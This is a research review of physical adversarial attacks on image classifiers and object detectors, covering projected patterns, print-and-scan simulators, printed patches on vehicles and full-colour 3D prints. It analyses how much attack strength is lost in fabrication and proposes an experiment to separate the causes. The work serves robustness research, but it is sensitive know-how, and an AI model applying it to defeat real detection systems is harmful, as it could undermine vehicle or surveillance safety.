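To get gradients for a projector attack, Huang and Ling projected 500 images onto the scene, photographed each one and trained a network called PCNet to predict the photograph from the projected image. The photography took three minutes and the training about six and a half. They point out that measuring the gradient for a 256 × 256 projector image directly, by changing one value at a time, would take 196,608 photographs per step.

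They compared the attack through PCNet with one that first changes the photograph digitally, then uses another network to work out what to project. Both networks learned from the same 500 pairs, and the two attacks changed the images by similar amounts. Over 13 scenes with ten target classes each, the attack through PCNet reached its target class in 68% of attempts on Inception-v3, 92% on ResNet-18 and 83% on VGG-16. The two-step attack did so in 20%, 41% and 34%. In one case, it required a bright pattern in a bucket's shadow, where the projector's light couldn't reach. This comparison is better evidence for learning from photographs than PAPLA provides, because both attacks used the projector.

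PCNet works for one scene, one camera position and one room light, so Huang and Ling trained a new one for each scene. They list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation. A successor, *CAPAA* (2025), tolerates some camera movement but doesn't combine gradients from several positions. *VIPA* (2026) combines them. It photographs the object from 18 viewpoints under many projected patterns and fits a cloud of flat, soft-edged discs, each with its own albedo and roughness. Because the attacker knows what the projector shows, the photographs contain the known light needed to tell paint from illumination. VIPA fits a separate term for the light in that room.

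Other attackers have learned how screens and posters look on camera. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) trains a network on photographs of a screen to predict how the camera changes the colours and contrast. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes PhysGAN, which learns from video of real roads to design posters that mislead a steering model.

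### Learned print-and-scan simulators

The same idea works for printers. A fitted colour map learns one output colour for each input colour, while an image-translation network can also learn how ink spreads, how the paper's texture shows through and how neighbouring colours interact. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) trained two such networks on small squares from 100 face images, printed on one Kyocera laser printer and scanned on one scanner, in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*.

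Pix2Pix and CycleGAN are both generative adversarial networks. A generator turns a digital image into an imitation scan, and a discriminator tries to tell imitations from real scans. Pix2Pix also penalises the difference from the real scan at each pixel, so it needs precisely aligned pairs. CycleGAN doesn't need pairs because it trains a second generator to turn scans back into digital images, then penalises any difference between an original image and the version converted there and back.

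Purnekar and colleagues attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. They scanned a printed page, altered the scan and printed it again on the same printer. This is a difficult test because the second printing puts back the traces that the attack tried to remove. For each document, the classifier examines the ten patches with the highest energy and takes a majority vote. The table shows the success rates of one attack algorithm, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), on 20 documents:

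| Optimisation | All patches, digital | All patches, reprinted | Ten highest-energy patches, reprinted | Documents, reprinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EOT | 100% | 27% | 16% | 10% |
| EOT with ordinary transformations | 96% | 75% | 34% | 25% |
| EOT with the learned simulators | 100% | 86% | 69% | 70% |

A second algorithm gave a similar result, succeeding on 20% of documents with ordinary EOT and 65% with the simulators. Purnekar and colleagues conclude that EOT alone isn't enough. However, EOT did survive reprinting on three-quarters of all patches, and its failures were mainly on the patches the classifier uses.

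The simulators may not account for all of the improvement. The attack that used them could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for ordinary EOT. Purnekar and colleagues report peak signal-to-noise ratios of 20.08 decibels for ordinary EOT and 13.12 decibels for the attack with the simulators. Using the formula $10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$, these correspond to typical pixel changes of about 0.10 and 0.22, so the changes were more than twice as large with the simulators. Testing ordinary EOT with the 0.4 limit would have shown how much the simulators themselves contributed.

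A second experiment, on a licence-plate detector, is closer to an ordinary physical attack. After printing and photographing, EOT alone succeeded on 11 of 19 plates, and EOT with CycleGAN on 14 of 19. Again, the attack with CycleGAN was allowed a larger maximum change, three times as large, although its typical change was only about a fifth larger (0.077 against 0.065). A difference of three plates could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't say how often the detector missed printed plates without a pattern.

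Unlike a measured colour chart, a learned simulator is a neural network, so the optimiser can also exploit its mistakes, just as it exploits the classifier's. Both simulators learned from faces, which look nothing like adversarial patterns. A printer can also turn different file colours into the same printed colour, and the original then can't be recovered from the print. CycleGAN's round-trip penalty nevertheless rewards a simulator for keeping those colours faintly different, and an attack could come to rely on a difference that the real printer erases.

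### PhyCamo's repainted backgrounds

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, RePaint, to create more varied images for camouflaging cars. PhyCamo shrinks an image so that the car looks farther away, and RePaint fills the empty border with new scenery. RePaint doesn't change the lighting, so PhyCamo varies it by shifting the brightness of the whole image, much as EOT does. According to the paper, this happens before the patterned car is pasted into the image, so the pattern doesn't become brighter or darker.

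The PhyCamo tests used a 1:64 model Audi, about 7 cm long, wrapped in printed camouflage optimised against YOLOv3. PhyCamo fooled YOLOv3 in 75.2% of photographs, and the next best method, ACTIVE, in 52.5%. But PhyCamo was also far stronger in the digital tests, at 96.7% to ACTIVE's 66.7%. It kept 78% of its digital success rate in print, about the same as ACTIVE (79%) and FCA (80%). The other four methods kept 55% to 69%.

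PhyCamo therefore worked well when printed mainly because it was stronger to begin with, and that strength may come more from its new loss function than from the repainted scenery. Zhang and colleagues credit the varied images, but their physical test doesn't include a version without them. They also ran ACTIVE without its own renderer, to compare only the loss functions. They don't report how often YOLOv3 missed the unpatterned model car.

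### The problem with 3D prints

A laser printer produces a page in seconds, while a full-colour 3D print usually takes hours. If each print took five hours, the 12 updates that Xu and colleagues made would take two and a half days, and the 1,000 updates that DPatch allows by default would take about seven months. Prints also vary, so a change in the loss might come from the printer rather than from the last update.

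Training a simulator beforehand would need fewer rounds of printing but more varied samples. Purnekar and colleagues got thousands of training examples from 100 flat pages. The colour of a resin print also depends on the object's shape, so the training set would need many shapes as well as many patterns. The photographs would have to cover different viewpoints and lighting, or the network would learn only how one print looks in one room.

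A brief search found no attack that learned the appearance of full-colour 3D prints from photographs. VIPA comes closest, but it learns the materials of an object that already exists. An attacker who wants to print a boat needs to predict its albedo and roughness before printing it.

One or two rounds of correction would still be practical. The attacker could print the boat, photograph it beside a reference chart, compare the photographs with renderings from the same viewpoints, and correct the simulation before printing again. This would catch errors that recur on that particular shape and don't show up on a flat chart, such as a fin that always comes out too dark.

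## How much attack strength is lost when the object is made

Printing a boat twice to correct its colours is worth the extra hours only if the first print loses much of the attack's strength. Published estimates of that loss range from almost none to all of it. Two research groups ran similar tests, filming printed patches on or near vehicles from above, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Printed patches seen from above

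In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. For each version, they optimised two patches, one of 160 × 160 pixels and one of 320 × 320, and pasted them into test images. As a control, they pasted in random patterns of the same sizes. The table covers the two versions that found vehicles reasonably well without a patch. Precision and recall are averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

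| Pasted patch | Version tuned on aircraft images: precision | Recall | Version tuned on drone images: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Small, random | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Small, optimised | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Large, random | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Large, optimised | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The optimised patches greatly reduced the precision of the detector version tuned on drone images but barely changed its recall. It still found nearly all the vehicles but also reported many false ones in and around the patch.

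Hartnett and colleagues then printed patches up to 1.2 m square on paper and fabric. They fixed the patches to the roof of a Jeep or laid them along its route through the California desert, while a drone filmed, mostly from about 120 m up. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated.

Printing probably wasn't the main cause of the failure. In close-up phone photographs, the prints still produced many false detections, while a blank white wall produced none. A patch also worked when the researchers pasted it digitally into a desert image.

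Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches failed because of their scale. One detector was trained on satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.3 m, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented an area 48 m wide. The printed patch was about 1.2 m wide, 40 times smaller. From 120 m away, a high-definition camera with the 84-degree field of view that Shrestha and colleagues simulated would record a patch that size as about 11 pixels wide. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. A simulation that showed the patches at their real size would therefore probably have predicted the failure. Light may have contributed too, because patches on the Jeep also failed in a phone photograph.

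Du, Chen and colleagues (*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, 2021) found that printed patches worked when seen from above. They attacked a version of YOLOv3 tuned on aerial images of cars, using either a patch on the car's roof (1.19 × 0.84 m) or three long strips on the ground around it. They filmed three cars in a street from a tenth floor, 40 m up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 m.

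Du and colleagues optimised each patch on photographs from the place where they would use it. They scaled it to roughly its real size and randomly varied its size, rotation, brightness and contrast. Hartnett and colleagues optimised on images from other places and varied the size of only one patch. These differences could explain much of the disagreement.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present. The printed figures are unweighted averages of the results that Du and colleagues published for each car, lighting condition and state of motion.

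| Patch | Optimised, digital | Random, digital | Optimised, printed | Range of the printed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 71.2% | 29.0% | 73.1% | 66% to 80% |
| Strips, street | 81.4% | 22.0% | 41.2% | 25% to 57% |
| Roof, car park | 87.8% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 25% to 79% |

The roof patch lost no measurable strength in the street, but its strength fell by 37 points in the car park. The strips lost about half their strength.

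Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, which makes the car park result hard to interpret. If a printed random pattern had reduced confidence by 51%, as the digital one did, the optimised print would have had no net effect, and the fabrication gap would be about 37 points. If the printed random pattern had done nothing, the net effect would have been 51 points in print and 36.5 digitally, making the attack seem about 15 points stronger in print. The available data aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

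A drop in confidence doesn't always hide a car from the detector. The white car in the car park kept 75% of its confidence score, so a score of 0.92 would have fallen to about 0.69, still above the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used to count detections.

Woo and Lee later repeated the digital tests and got similar results, including an 85.5% reduction for the strips. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and has the same eleven values and frame totals, so it doesn't add a second physical experiment. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee, along with Hartnett and colleagues, as independent evidence of a gap, but the shared physical results should count only once.

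Woo and Lee offer a plausible reason why the strips lost more strength than the roof patch in the street. A roof patch moves with the car. The strips are always in the right place in a digital image, but on the ground, small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partial occlusion alter their position relative to the car, and better printing wouldn't fix this.

### Full-colour 3D prints

Athalye and colleagues had printed only a turtle and a baseball. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) tested its attack, TT3D, on 20 objects printed on a Stratasys J850 resin printer. The researchers optimised ten objects against the classifier ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121. They filmed each object on three backgrounds, slowly circling it with a phone for about 20 seconds, and ran the frames, about 200 per video, through 11 classifiers.

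The table summarises the success rates in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*:

| Optimised against | Background | Success on that classifier | Mean success on the other ten | Range on the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 81% | 51% | 31% to 80% |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 76% | 44% | 21% to 63% |
| ResNet-101 | 3 | 92% | 60% | 30% to 90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 79% | 33% | 21% to 43% |
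| DenseNet-121 | 2 | 83% | 39% | 32% to 62% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3 | 85% | 42% | 30% to 77% |

Full-colour resin prints can remain strongly adversarial despite colour errors and translucency. Changing the classifier reduced success much more than changing the background did, but the background mattered too. Objects optimised against ResNet-101 fooled the related classifier ResNet-50 in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another.

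These rates don't show how much strength the objects lost in printing, because the objects and viewpoints also differed between the two tests. In simulation, the researchers tested 100 objects from 100 random viewpoints each, but they printed only ten objects per attacked classifier and filmed each along a single circular path. They also don't describe filming an unoptimised print. That matters less here than in the tests by Du and colleagues because TT3D is a targeted attack. One of its examples makes a classifier label a loaf of bread as a stove, a mistake it would rarely make with an ordinary loaf.

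Test results since 2025 remain mixed. PhyCamo and R-PGA still worked well on model cars, while the printed patches of Biton and colleagues lost most of the effect they had digitally. These tests all used flat prints or stickers, so they don't show whether newer attacks lose less strength in full-colour resin.

### What a fair comparison needs

The car park example shows why an estimate needs a printed control as well as a digital one. The control's size matters because covering part of an object can by itself reduce a detector's accuracy. In the digital tests by Woo and Lee, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 56.2% on the street images without patches, 20.0% with a random pattern on each roof and 6.0% with the optimised patch. The random pattern alone caused 72% of the drop. With a smaller control, some of this effect would have been wrongly attributed to the optimised pattern.

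The simulated images should show the object from the same positions as the photographs. In simulation, the decal that Shrestha and colleagues optimised fooled the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 in 28.9% of views within 10 degrees of straight down, but in only 4.0% of views 40 to 50 degrees from straight down. If researchers simulated the first set of views and photographed the second, even a perfect print would seem to have lost 86% of its strength.

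Matching the views requires knowing where the camera was. Shrestha and colleagues tried to work this out from a printed frame of markers around the scene, but they had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so its measured width was only 0.55 times its height instead of equal to it. They used the size of the vehicle instead:

$$d=\frac{f\,L}{L_{\text{px}}}$$

Here $L$ is the real length of the vehicle, $L_{\text{px}}$ is its length in pixels in the photograph, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $d$ is the distance. If a model car 0.20 m long spans 600 pixels in a photograph with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, the camera was 1 m away. For a 1:24 model, this corresponds to 24 m from a full-size car. The formula gives only the distance, so researchers also need the viewing angle to render the same image.

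Frames from the same video aren't independent, and a standard formula estimates how many independent images they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Each success rate for the printed TT3D objects comes from ten videos of $m = 200$ frames, or $n = 2{,}000$ frames in total. If the correlation $r$ between the results of two frames from the same video were 0.5, which is only an illustration, those frames would give about as much information as 20 independent images. For a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 18 percentage points, compared with less than 2 if the frames were independent.

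The tests by Du and colleagues have the same problem. They recorded 4,699 frames in the street with patches and 526 without, which at 25 frames per second is about three minutes of video with patches and 21 seconds without. They also used only three cars, and the number of cars matters more than the number of frames.

### What zero successes can rule out

A test in which the printed pattern never works may seem to show that it lost all its strength, but a small test can't rule out a low success rate. If the true success rate is $p$ and the photographs are independent, the chance of no successes in $n$ photographs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

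$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent photographs, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.348 |
| 21 | 0.133 |
| 24 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.030 |

The decal that Shrestha and colleagues printed failed in all 21 photographs, but a decal that kept its simulated success rate of 0.121 would still fail in all 21 about 7% of the time. They would have needed at least 24 photographs, all of them failures, to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

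The photographs weren't independent either, because Shrestha and colleagues took the 21 pairs from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always gave the same result, the test would amount to seven trials. The bound would then be 0.35, and a decal that lost no strength would still have about a 41% chance of failing every time. The true bound is probably between 0.133 and 0.35.

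Hartnett and colleagues have a similar problem despite having so much footage. Counting each of the 22 videos as one trial gives a bound of 0.127, but all of them show the same Jeep at the same site. More videos would tighten the bound but wouldn't show how much strength the patches lost in printing, because the patches were probably too small in the image to work even if printed perfectly.

Detecting a partial loss takes many more photographs than ruling out the simulated success rate after a run of failures. If printing halved a success rate of 0.121 to about 0.06, researchers would need about 190 independent photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss in a two-sided test at the 5% level, even if they knew the simulated rate exactly. If printing halved a success rate of 0.80, about ten would be enough. Researchers who want to measure the fabrication gap should therefore start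 with an attack that works very well in simulation.

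## Which mismatch costs the most

A printed boat's colours and finish, the lighting and the camera position usually all differ from the simulation, so measuring how much strength the boat has lost doesn't show what weakened it. To find out, researchers have to change one of these factors and keep the rest the same. A few studies have done this, mostly in simulation.

### Colour error and lost detail

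Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, tested how much colour error a patch can tolerate. The patches were meant to make ResNet50, a standard image classifier, predict a chosen class. Shao pasted them into 1,000 images and tested them on a second, separately trained ResNet50. To make some patches less conspicuous, Shao limited how much of the brightness scale they could use, from the full range of 1 for an ordinary patch down to 0.24 for the most restricted.

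Shao then changed the finished patches in three ways. A uniform shift adds the same amount to every colour value. Random drift changes each value by a random amount, up to a fixed percentage of that value, as a rough imitation of printing errors. A 3 × 3 blur mixes each pixel with its immediate neighbours. The table gives the success rates:

| Brightness range | Unchanged | Uniform shift | 10% drift | 20% drift | Blur |
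|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary patch) | 89.4% | 90.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 87.9% | 84.2% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 75.3% | 68.6% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

The uniform shift made no measurable difference. With 20% drift, the ordinary patch lost 6 points, while the most restricted one lost 47. Tolerance to colour error therefore depends on the pattern. The success rate in simulation doesn't predict it, since the ordinary patch and the one with a range of 0.35 were equally strong before the drift but 16 points apart after it.

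The narrow range probably explains the difference. Shao's method pulls the restricted patches towards white, so many of their values should be high. A value of 0.9 can drift by up to 0.18, which is three-quarters of a range of 0.24 but less than a fifth of the full range. An attacker therefore needs more accurate colours for an inconspicuous patch than for a garish one.

Real printing errors fall somewhere between Shao's two colour tests, because a printer can get every saturated blue wrong in the same way and still print greys correctly. The available colours can also matter. Shrestha and colleagues optimised decals whose simulated attack rate ranged from 0.035 to 0.136 when only the hues differed.

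Blur weakened every patch more than any of the colour changes did. Shao doesn't give the exact weights, but a common 3 × 3 blur, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in each direction, erases stripes two pixels apart and halves the contrast of stripes four pixels apart. The illustrative resin blur from the earlier section, with a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, would blur a 70-pixel-wide patch about this much if the patch were printed 4 cm wide. The same resin would do less damage to a larger print.

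*Breaking the Illusion* also found that detail matters more than colour, using a different detector and patch. Digitally reducing the number of colours in the image left the patch about as effective as the original, but filtering out enough fine detail made it completely ineffective. Neither study optimised its patches to withstand blur, so a patch optimised with blur in EOT would probably lose less strength.

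### Lighting against viewing angle on road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark that can remove realistic lighting or realistic geometry from a test while keeping the patch the same. It contains 14,651 road signs in street photographs. For each sign, it stores a perspective transformation, which fits a patch to the sign's position and tilt, and two numbers for the light:

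$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

Here $P$ is a value in the patch file. The researchers set $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.6, black in the patch becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.6, so the patch keeps 40% of its contrast.

They then measured the mean average precision (mAP) of two detectors on signs with adversarial patches. A lower score means a stronger attack.

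| How the test draws the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| With perspective and relighting | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| With relighting, but only the right position and size | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| With perspective, but no relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Leaving out lighting makes the attack look 14 to 17 points stronger than it is, while leaving out tilt makes it look only 1 to 3 points stronger. The choice of percentiles can matter more than tilt. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th lowered Faster R-CNN's score by about 6 points because the patch kept more contrast.

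The average covers large differences between signs. Without relighting, Faster R-CNN's score fell by 3 points on upside-down triangles and by 28 on small diamonds. On medium-sized rectangles, YOLOF's score fell from 52.3 to 12.7.

Random colour changes during optimisation made little difference to the patches' strength. In the benchmark's larger version, with 100 types of sign, Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of the signs when the patch was optimised without colour changes, and between 15.5% and 16.1% when it was optimised with one of three levels of them. If the light removes most of a patch's contrast, too little may remain for randomisation to help.

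Lighting may not matter more than geometry for other objects. Road signs are flat and usually face the traffic, so their tilt distorts a patch much less than the curve of a car's bonnet would. The relighting is also uniform across each sign, so it can't reproduce a highlight or a shadow edge. Hingun and colleagues checked their rendering against photographs of 44 printed patches on real signs. The best relighting method had a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they compared pixels, not detectors' reactions.

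### Printed patches in one room

*Breaking the Illusion* tested two kinds of patch, both printed on ordinary paper, under varied conditions. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. A "global" patch can lie anywhere in the scene and is meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting the objects around it. A "local" patch has to overlap a single object to hide it from YOLOv5.

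The brightness test raised the room light from 4 to 61 lux at a fixed exposure. Dim light had little effect on the global patch. Once the image became bright enough to clip, YOLOv3 scored as well with the printed patch as without one. The digital patch performed the same at every brightness, so the digital test would not have revealed the failure.

The local patch gave less consistent results. These are YOLOv5's confidence scores for three of the objects, where lower means a stronger attack:

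| Light | Person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 6 lux, patch | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux, patch | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux, patch | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux, patch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Brighter light made the patch stronger on the person and the bottle but much weaker on the tennis racket. The researchers suggest that the local patch may have clipped less, but they say the differences need more testing. They give scores without a patch only for normal light, so bright light may have lowered the person's score even without a patch.

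The effect of brightness also varies in other physical tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that printed patches weakened as the light got brighter, while the camouflages that Lou and colleagues printed mostly did better in normal light than in strong or low light.

For hue, the researchers compared detections under a real coloured lamp with those in their network's digital imitation of it. With the patch in the scene, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, so the patch was much weaker under real coloured light than the imitation suggested. However, the imitation network was trained on only 23 photographs, and the gap may also reflect how the digital changes affected the other objects.

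The printed global patch failed under lamp hues between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel (mostly blues and purples). The local patch was weakest at hues below 30 degrees and above 300 (mostly reds and pinks). The local patch got its best result on the plant at 248 degrees, where the global patch failed, so a single penalty for the colour of the light wouldn't describe both patches.

Geometry caused similar failures in print and in simulation. The global patch tolerated tilts of up to about 40 degrees, but turning it more than 20 degrees in its own plane removed its effect. Digitally, it also stopped working more than about 400 pixels from its target. Tilting the local patch 30 degrees one way left the cup undetected, but tilting it the same amount the other way raised the confidence to 0.43. Tilting a sheet towards or away from a lamp also changes the light on it, so even this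 test may not fully isolate geometry.

### Camera position and distance

Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, tested which conditions an attacker needs to randomise. They optimised posters to make a tracker, a model that follows one target through a video, lock onto the poster instead of a person walking past it. In simulation, they changed the range of one scene variable at a time, averaged ten runs per setting, and measured how much worse the tracker did with the adversarial poster than with an inert one.

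For this attack, the poster's size and the range of camera positions mattered more than the colour and brightness of the light. Halving the poster's size made the attack fail, and changing the range of camera positions also had a clear effect. Fixing the light at one brightness and colour during optimisation made little difference to the attack's final strength, while a wider range of lighting slowed the optimisation a lot. The simulated poster was completely matte and had one distant light source, so the comparison doesn't cover highlights.

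Wiyatno and Xu also showed the posters on a television in a real room, using a calibration target to correct much of the camera's colour error. The tracker locked firmly onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs with a stationary drone, but in only 6 of 18 runs when the drone followed the person. They blame motion blur, uneven light and reflections that slid across the screen as the camera moved. But the drone's momentum also often brought the person back into view, and because all of these changed at once, the test can't separate their effects. They observed that both the television and a printed poster reflected some light like a mirror, but did not measure how much this weakened the attack.

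*AdvScene* tested geometry more directly by comparing two ways of predicting how well a printed patch would work in seven real scenes. One method pasted a flat patch into the image and distorted it to imitate a new view. The other placed the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The predicted success rates had 93.54% agreement with photographs for the flat method and 99.30% for the 3D method. The average difference is small, but in close views from the side, the flat method could predict a high success rate for a patch that almost never worked.

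Patches weaken with distance because they cover fewer pixels. In photographs of a printed patch, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from 0 to 9 m away. How a pattern fits a curved surface also matters. The camouflage by Liu and colleagues lost about half its effect on Faster R-CNN without their mapping correction. A simulation with the right distance and shape can predict both losses before anyone prints the object.

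### The measured effects side by side

The table lists the effect of each mismatch when researchers changed it alone, or as nearly alone as they could. Empty cells mark mismatches that none of these studies isolated.

| Mismatch | How it weakens the pattern | Measured effect | Test | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift | Moves all values together | Less than 2 points of success rate (Shao) | Simulated | Moderate |
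| Random colour error | Changes the differences between neighbouring pixels | Loss of 6 points for an ordinary patch, 47 for the most restricted one (Shao) | Simulated | Moderate that the pattern matters, low for real printers |
| Blur | Averages out fine detail | Loss of 42 to 67 points (Shao) | Simulated | Moderate |
| Gloss and roughness | Highlights wash out dark colours | | | |
| Cast shadows | Add an edge unrelated to the pattern | | | |
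| Reduced contrast from the light | Brings dark and bright values closer together | 14 to 17 points of mAP (Hingun and colleagues) | Simulated | Moderate for road signs |
| Overexposure | Clips bright colours to white | Complete loss for one patch (*Breaking the Illusion*) | Physical | Low, one scene |
| Coloured light | Changes colours unevenly | mAP of 0.40, against 0.14 in a digital imitation (*Breaking the Illusion*) | Physical and simulated | Low |
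| Viewing angle | Squeezes and skews the pattern | 1 to 3 points of mAP (Hingun and colleagues) | Simulated | Moderate for road signs, low for other objects |
| Distance | Leaves fewer pixels for the pattern | Detector's AP rises from 60% to 85% (*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*) | Physical | Low |
| Poor fit on a curved surface | Stretches the pattern | About half the effect (Liu and colleagues) | Physical | Low, one print |

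The mismatches can't be ranked from these numbers, because a point of success rate isn't worth the same as a point of mAP and the researchers chose the size of each change. If Shao had used a gentler blur or a stronger colour drift, the order of those two rows could have been different. Blur also caused the largest loss in a test where the classifier saw the patch at full resolution. A photo of a car taken from across the street would lose that detail anyway.

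The specular calculation in the section on highlights suggests that gloss can remove most of the contrast between black and white patches from some viewpoints. Gloss could therefore weaken an adversarial object as much as anything in the table, but the calculation doesn't show how often a model would recover the right answer.

### Why the losses don't add up

Even if every row used the same scale, adding the losses would give the wrong total. One reason is clipping. Suppose two neighbouring patches have brightness 0.1 and 0.6, and the camera records anything above 1 as 1:

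| Condition | Dark patch | Bright patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Highlight that adds 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Exposure twice as long | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The highlight alone removes a fifth of the difference and the longer exposure alone increases it, but together they erase the pattern. A camera on automatic exposure might instead halve the exposure in response to the highlight, recording 0.3 and 0.55, a difference of 0.25. The effect of gloss therefore depends on the camera's settings, and the clipping failure in *Breaking the Illusion* might not occur with automatic exposure.

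The model can also turn a gradual loss of contrast into a sudden failure of the attack. Suppose a printer preserves 65% of a pattern's contrast and the lighting preserves 70% of what remains, leaving 45.5%. If the attack needs half of the original contrast to work, only the two losses together stop it. If it needs 80%, either loss is enough to stop it, so removing just one doesn't help. In the second case, a researcher who fixed only the printer's colours could wrongly conclude that colour didn't matter.

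The same change can also affect models differently. Using measured ink colours strengthened Shrestha and colleagues' decal against some models and weakened it against others. Leaving out realistic light had a bigger effect on YOLOF than on Faster R-CNN. Shao's figures cover only ResNet50.

Hingun and colleagues' results show how hard it is to divide a gap among its causes. They also tested patches on drawings of signs placed at random in photographs, as many earlier studies had done. For the smallest patches on Faster R-CNN, the attack succeeded 73% of the time in this synthetic test and 39% of the time on the realistic benchmark. Leaving out relighting alone raised the success rate by 14 points. Relighting doesn't necessarily account for 14 of the 34 points between the two tests, though, because the synthetic test also used different signs, placements and patches, and the effect of each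 may depend on the others.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, would measure both the separate losses and how they interact. An attacker's boat could vary in three ways:

- The printer receives either the original texture or a version corrected with a measured colour map.
- The surface is either glossy or matte.
- The light is either diffuse, from all sides, or directional, from a single lamp that casts a shadow of the cabin.

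This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each needs a control boat with an unoptimised pattern in similar colours, so there are 16 sets of photographs. The researchers should optimise the texture once and use it in every combination. If they optimised a new texture for each finish or lamp, they would measure how well the attack adapts to the change, not how much strength a fixed texture loses.

Resin prints usually come out glossy, so the researchers could photograph each boat, spray it with matte varnish and photograph it again. Both finishes would then have the same printing errors. The diffuse and directional lighting should be equally bright at a reference card beside the boat, or an effect of brightness could be mistaken for an effect of direction. The camera also needs a fixed exposure and white balance.

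Comparing the cells would separate highlights from shadows. With $s$ for the success rate net of the control, the extra cost of gloss under the lamp is:

$$H=\big(s_{\text{matte, lamp}}-s_{\text{gloss, lamp}}\big)-\big(s_{\text{matte, diffuse}}-s_{\text{gloss, diffuse}}\big)$$

Suppose the matte boat succeeds 80% of the time in diffuse light and 65% under the lamp, while the glossy boat succeeds 75% of the time in diffuse light and 35% under the lamp. Shadows and uneven light lower the matte boat's success rate by 15 points, and gloss lowers the success rate in diffuse light by 5 points. These two effects add up to 20 points, but the glossy boat under the lamp is 45 points below the matte boat in diffuse light. The extra 25 points are $H$, the effect of the lamp's highlight.

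The number of photographs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A common rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two success rates, at the 5% level, is:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two rates and $n$ is the number of independent photographs in each group. For a drop from 80% to 60%, $n$ is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.04 = 84. Measuring the overall effect of one factor takes only 21 photographs per cell, because four cells contribute to each side of the comparison. Detecting an interaction such as $H$ of the same size takes four times as many, so each cell needs 84.

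| Part of the experiment | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of photographs | 8 cells × 2 patterns | 16 |
| Photographs | 16 sets × 84 | 1,344 |
| Renderings | 1,344 photographs × 4 | 5,376 |
| Prints | 7 textures × 2 colour versions × 2 patterns | 28 |

Each photograph needs four renderings from the same camera position. One includes all three factors, and the other three each leave out a different one (the printer's colours, the highlights or the directional light). *REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023) describes an open-source tool that could produce them, since it simulates reflections and shadows with ray tracing. If leaving out the highlights raises the simulated success rate by 25 points, and the matte print does 25 points better than the glossy one under the lamp, the renderer has predicted the effect of gloss correctly. If the complete rendering still predicts far more success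 than the photographs show, something outside the three factors, such as translucency, is weakening the attack.

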